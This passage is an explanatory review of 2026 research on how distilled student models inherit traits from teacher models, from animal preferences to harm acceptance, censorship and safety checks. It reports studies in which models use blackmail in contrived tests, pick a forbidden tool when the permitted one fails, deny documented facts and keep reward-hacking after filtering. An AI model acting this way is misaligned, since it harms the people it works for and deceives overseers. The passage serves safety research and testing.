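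It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary training. Many of the experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size, and disappeared when training updated all the weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer after training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. So LoRA is not necessary, though it may make the effect much easier to produce.

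### Students from a different starting point

A shared starting point is not strictly necessary either. Tang and colleagues varied what teacher and student had in common and trained the students on the teacher's numbers. The table shows the share of students that preferred the target animal more than every comparison student did, and the median increase in preference among those students.

| Teacher and student | Share above every comparison student | Median rise, in points |
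|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect occurs between different models but is usually weak. In on-policy distillation, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, the 160-million-parameter model's preference transferred to every larger related model, up to 2.8 billion parameters, while little transferred from any of them to it. If this holds for larger models, downscaling would be less exposed to the effect than training a larger model from a smaller one.

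Broader attitudes can transfer more strongly than a favourite animal. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept harm to people for the sake of a goal and the other to avoid it. Both copies and the original then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen trained students from other model families on only the correct answers and tested how often each student avoided a harmful option in workplace scenarios.

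| Teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student | Granite-4.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to accept harm | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| Original | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Trained to avoid harm | 58.7% | 51.5% |

With Mistral models as teachers, the effect was weaker, and the Granite students hardly differed. The original Qwen3-32B and the Qwen2.5 student may be related because they share a developer, but Granite comes from IBM.

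### A censored teacher and an uncensored student

*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a July 2026 paper from the AI company CTGT, reports a much more reassuring result. CTGT trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash, which avoids or softens many topics that are sensitive in China. The researchers wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a Chinese topic with a similar one elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward famine and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four judge models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

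The table shows the results for the 76 pairs on core political topics. The gap is the average difference within each pair, so it does not penalise a model that avoids difficult subjects in general.

| Model | Chinese topics | Matched topics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| Student of DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |
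| Student of its own corrected answers | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |

The matched questions make this a careful test, and CTGT released its questions and evaluation code. The company sells models for finance, so it benefits from showing that Chinese teachers are safe to use. The headline of Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* is too broad. CTGT showed that one student did not acquire censorship from DeepSeek's model, but it did not remove the censorship from that model.

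Arthur Conmy found the opposite in *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026). The teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which actively denied about 44 percent of documented facts on topics the Chinese government censors. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, an American base model that denied about 1 percent of them. After training on the teacher's answers to 20,000 general prompts, the student denied about 35 percent. A filter flagged only four of the examples as sensitive in China, and removing them did not solve the problem.

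### What could reconcile the results

The most likely explanation is a combination of the range of prompts and how much the student had already learned. CTGT used only financial questions, and its student was a finished assistant with established ways of answering political questions. Conmy used prompts from many subjects, and the student was a base model that learned to behave as an assistant almost entirely from the censored teacher.

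*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) provides good evidence that the prompts used in distillation affect how much of a teacher's harmful behaviour a student acquires. The students started from the same Llama model, which gave harmful answers 6.7 percent of the time, and learned from teachers that did so 83.3 percent of the time. After on-policy distillation on 1,200 varied prompts, the students gave harmful answers 67.2 percent of the time, compared with 24.5 percent after distillation on 7,500 mathematics problems. The teacher determined which kinds of harmful behaviour the students acquired.

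Weak transfer in CTGT's experiment is plausible, especially between unrelated models, because its financial questions resemble the mathematics problems more than the varied prompts. But narrow prompts do not guarantee safety. Tang and Yen shifted the behaviour of finished students using only science and reasoning questions. A general attitude towards harm may affect more of a teacher's wording than censorship of particular topics does.

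A finished student can pick up more of its teacher's behavior than a base model does. Conmy trained two students on answers from Google's Gemma 4 31B, which almost always uses blackmail in a test where blackmail serves its goal. Training raised the blackmail rate from about 5 percent to 26 percent in a finished Nvidia model, but the rate stayed at 0 to 1 percent in a Qwen base model.

To separate the explanations, researchers could train both a base model and a finished assistant on the same censored teacher, once with financial questions and once with general ones. If only the base model became censored on general questions, the student's earlier training would be the better explanation. If both models did, the range of prompts would be the better explanation.

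### Refusals, honesty and cheating

A teacher's safety behaviours do not all pass to the student together. In Tang and Yen's experiments, the students' willingness to accept harm followed their teachers', but their rate of refusing dangerous requests showed no consistent pattern. The teachers' own refusal rates had barely changed, so this result does not rule out that refusals can transfer. The experiments also show that a student can pass a refusal test despite having learned to make riskier decisions.

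Dishonesty can transfer, as it did from the censored teacher to its student in Conmy's work. The evidence on cheating is less direct. Tang and Yen gave students a task in which the permitted tool kept failing and a forbidden one was available. When the forbidden tool's name made the harm obvious, students of the harm-accepting teacher chose it more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher did. The results were less consistent when the name sounded harmless. Askin and colleagues also cite work on reward hacking in which a model still behaved badly even though developers had removed the examples of cheating from its training data.

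Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* studied three unwanted traits in Gemini 3 Flash: expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly says it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and using blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers trained the base version of the model on 10,000 prompts from the open Olmo project. The blackmail and the doubts about the date appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, and largely disappeared when the answers came from Olmo's original training data. Negative emotion depended little on which model had written the answers.

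Removing the prompts most closely linked to blackmail or to doubts about the date had almost no effect. The prompts linked to blackmail were 540 that led to role-play, and when the researchers kept them but used Olmo's answers, the blackmail stopped. Conmy found a similar but weaker result with the Nvidia student. Deleting role-play prompts left the blackmail rate at 26 percent, while having another model answer them lowered it to 8.7 percent. Replacing the answers shows the student a different way to respond, instead of leaving it to generalise from the teacher's remaining answers.

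### Checks on the student

A student model needs its own safety tests, because tests of its teacher can miss the student's unwanted tendencies. Google relied on Gemini 3 Pro's safety tests for the less capable Flash, which makes sense for dangerous abilities but not for unwanted tendencies. In Google DeepMind's experiment, students used blackmail more often than the teachers that had written their training data.

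A better check is to train a second student on the same prompts with answers from a different teacher. A trait that both students develop probably comes from the prompts or the base model, while one that only a single student develops probably comes from its teacher. The tests should cover decisions in long agent tasks as well as refusals. Matched questions like CTGT's can show whether a problem is specific to one topic.

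Detecting rare misbehaviour takes many trials. A student that misbehaves 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 independent trials without a failure, and a 5 percent chance of getting through 300.

The system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, can also affect test results. Nief and colleagues trained a student on data from a teacher model that favoured wolves, then asked the student for its favourite animal. It answered "wolf" 50.4 percent of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9 percent without it, close to the original model's 8.9 percent. A developer should therefore test the student with its training prompt, with the prompt customers will use and with no system prompt.

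Developers can also look for hidden traits in the training data. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) shows that simple numerical summaries of the text can help identify a dataset's bias, even when filters have failed to remove it. Tang and Yen found that their two opposed teachers would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2 percent of positions. Leaving those positions out of training reduced the difference between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points without a significant loss in science scores. Finding those positions requires a second version of the teacher, which a company is more likely to have for its own models than for a competitor's.

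If a check finds a problem, more safety training may only partly fix it. Tang and Yen trained their Qwen2.5 students to prefer safer answers. The harm-accepting teacher's student then avoided harm 39.3 percent of the time, up from 31.0, but the original teacher's student rose to 52.1 percent. Changing the teacher can work better. Askin and colleagues retrained students that had learned to give harmful answers, using a well-behaved teacher and varied prompts, and their rate of harmful answers fell back close to the original model's.
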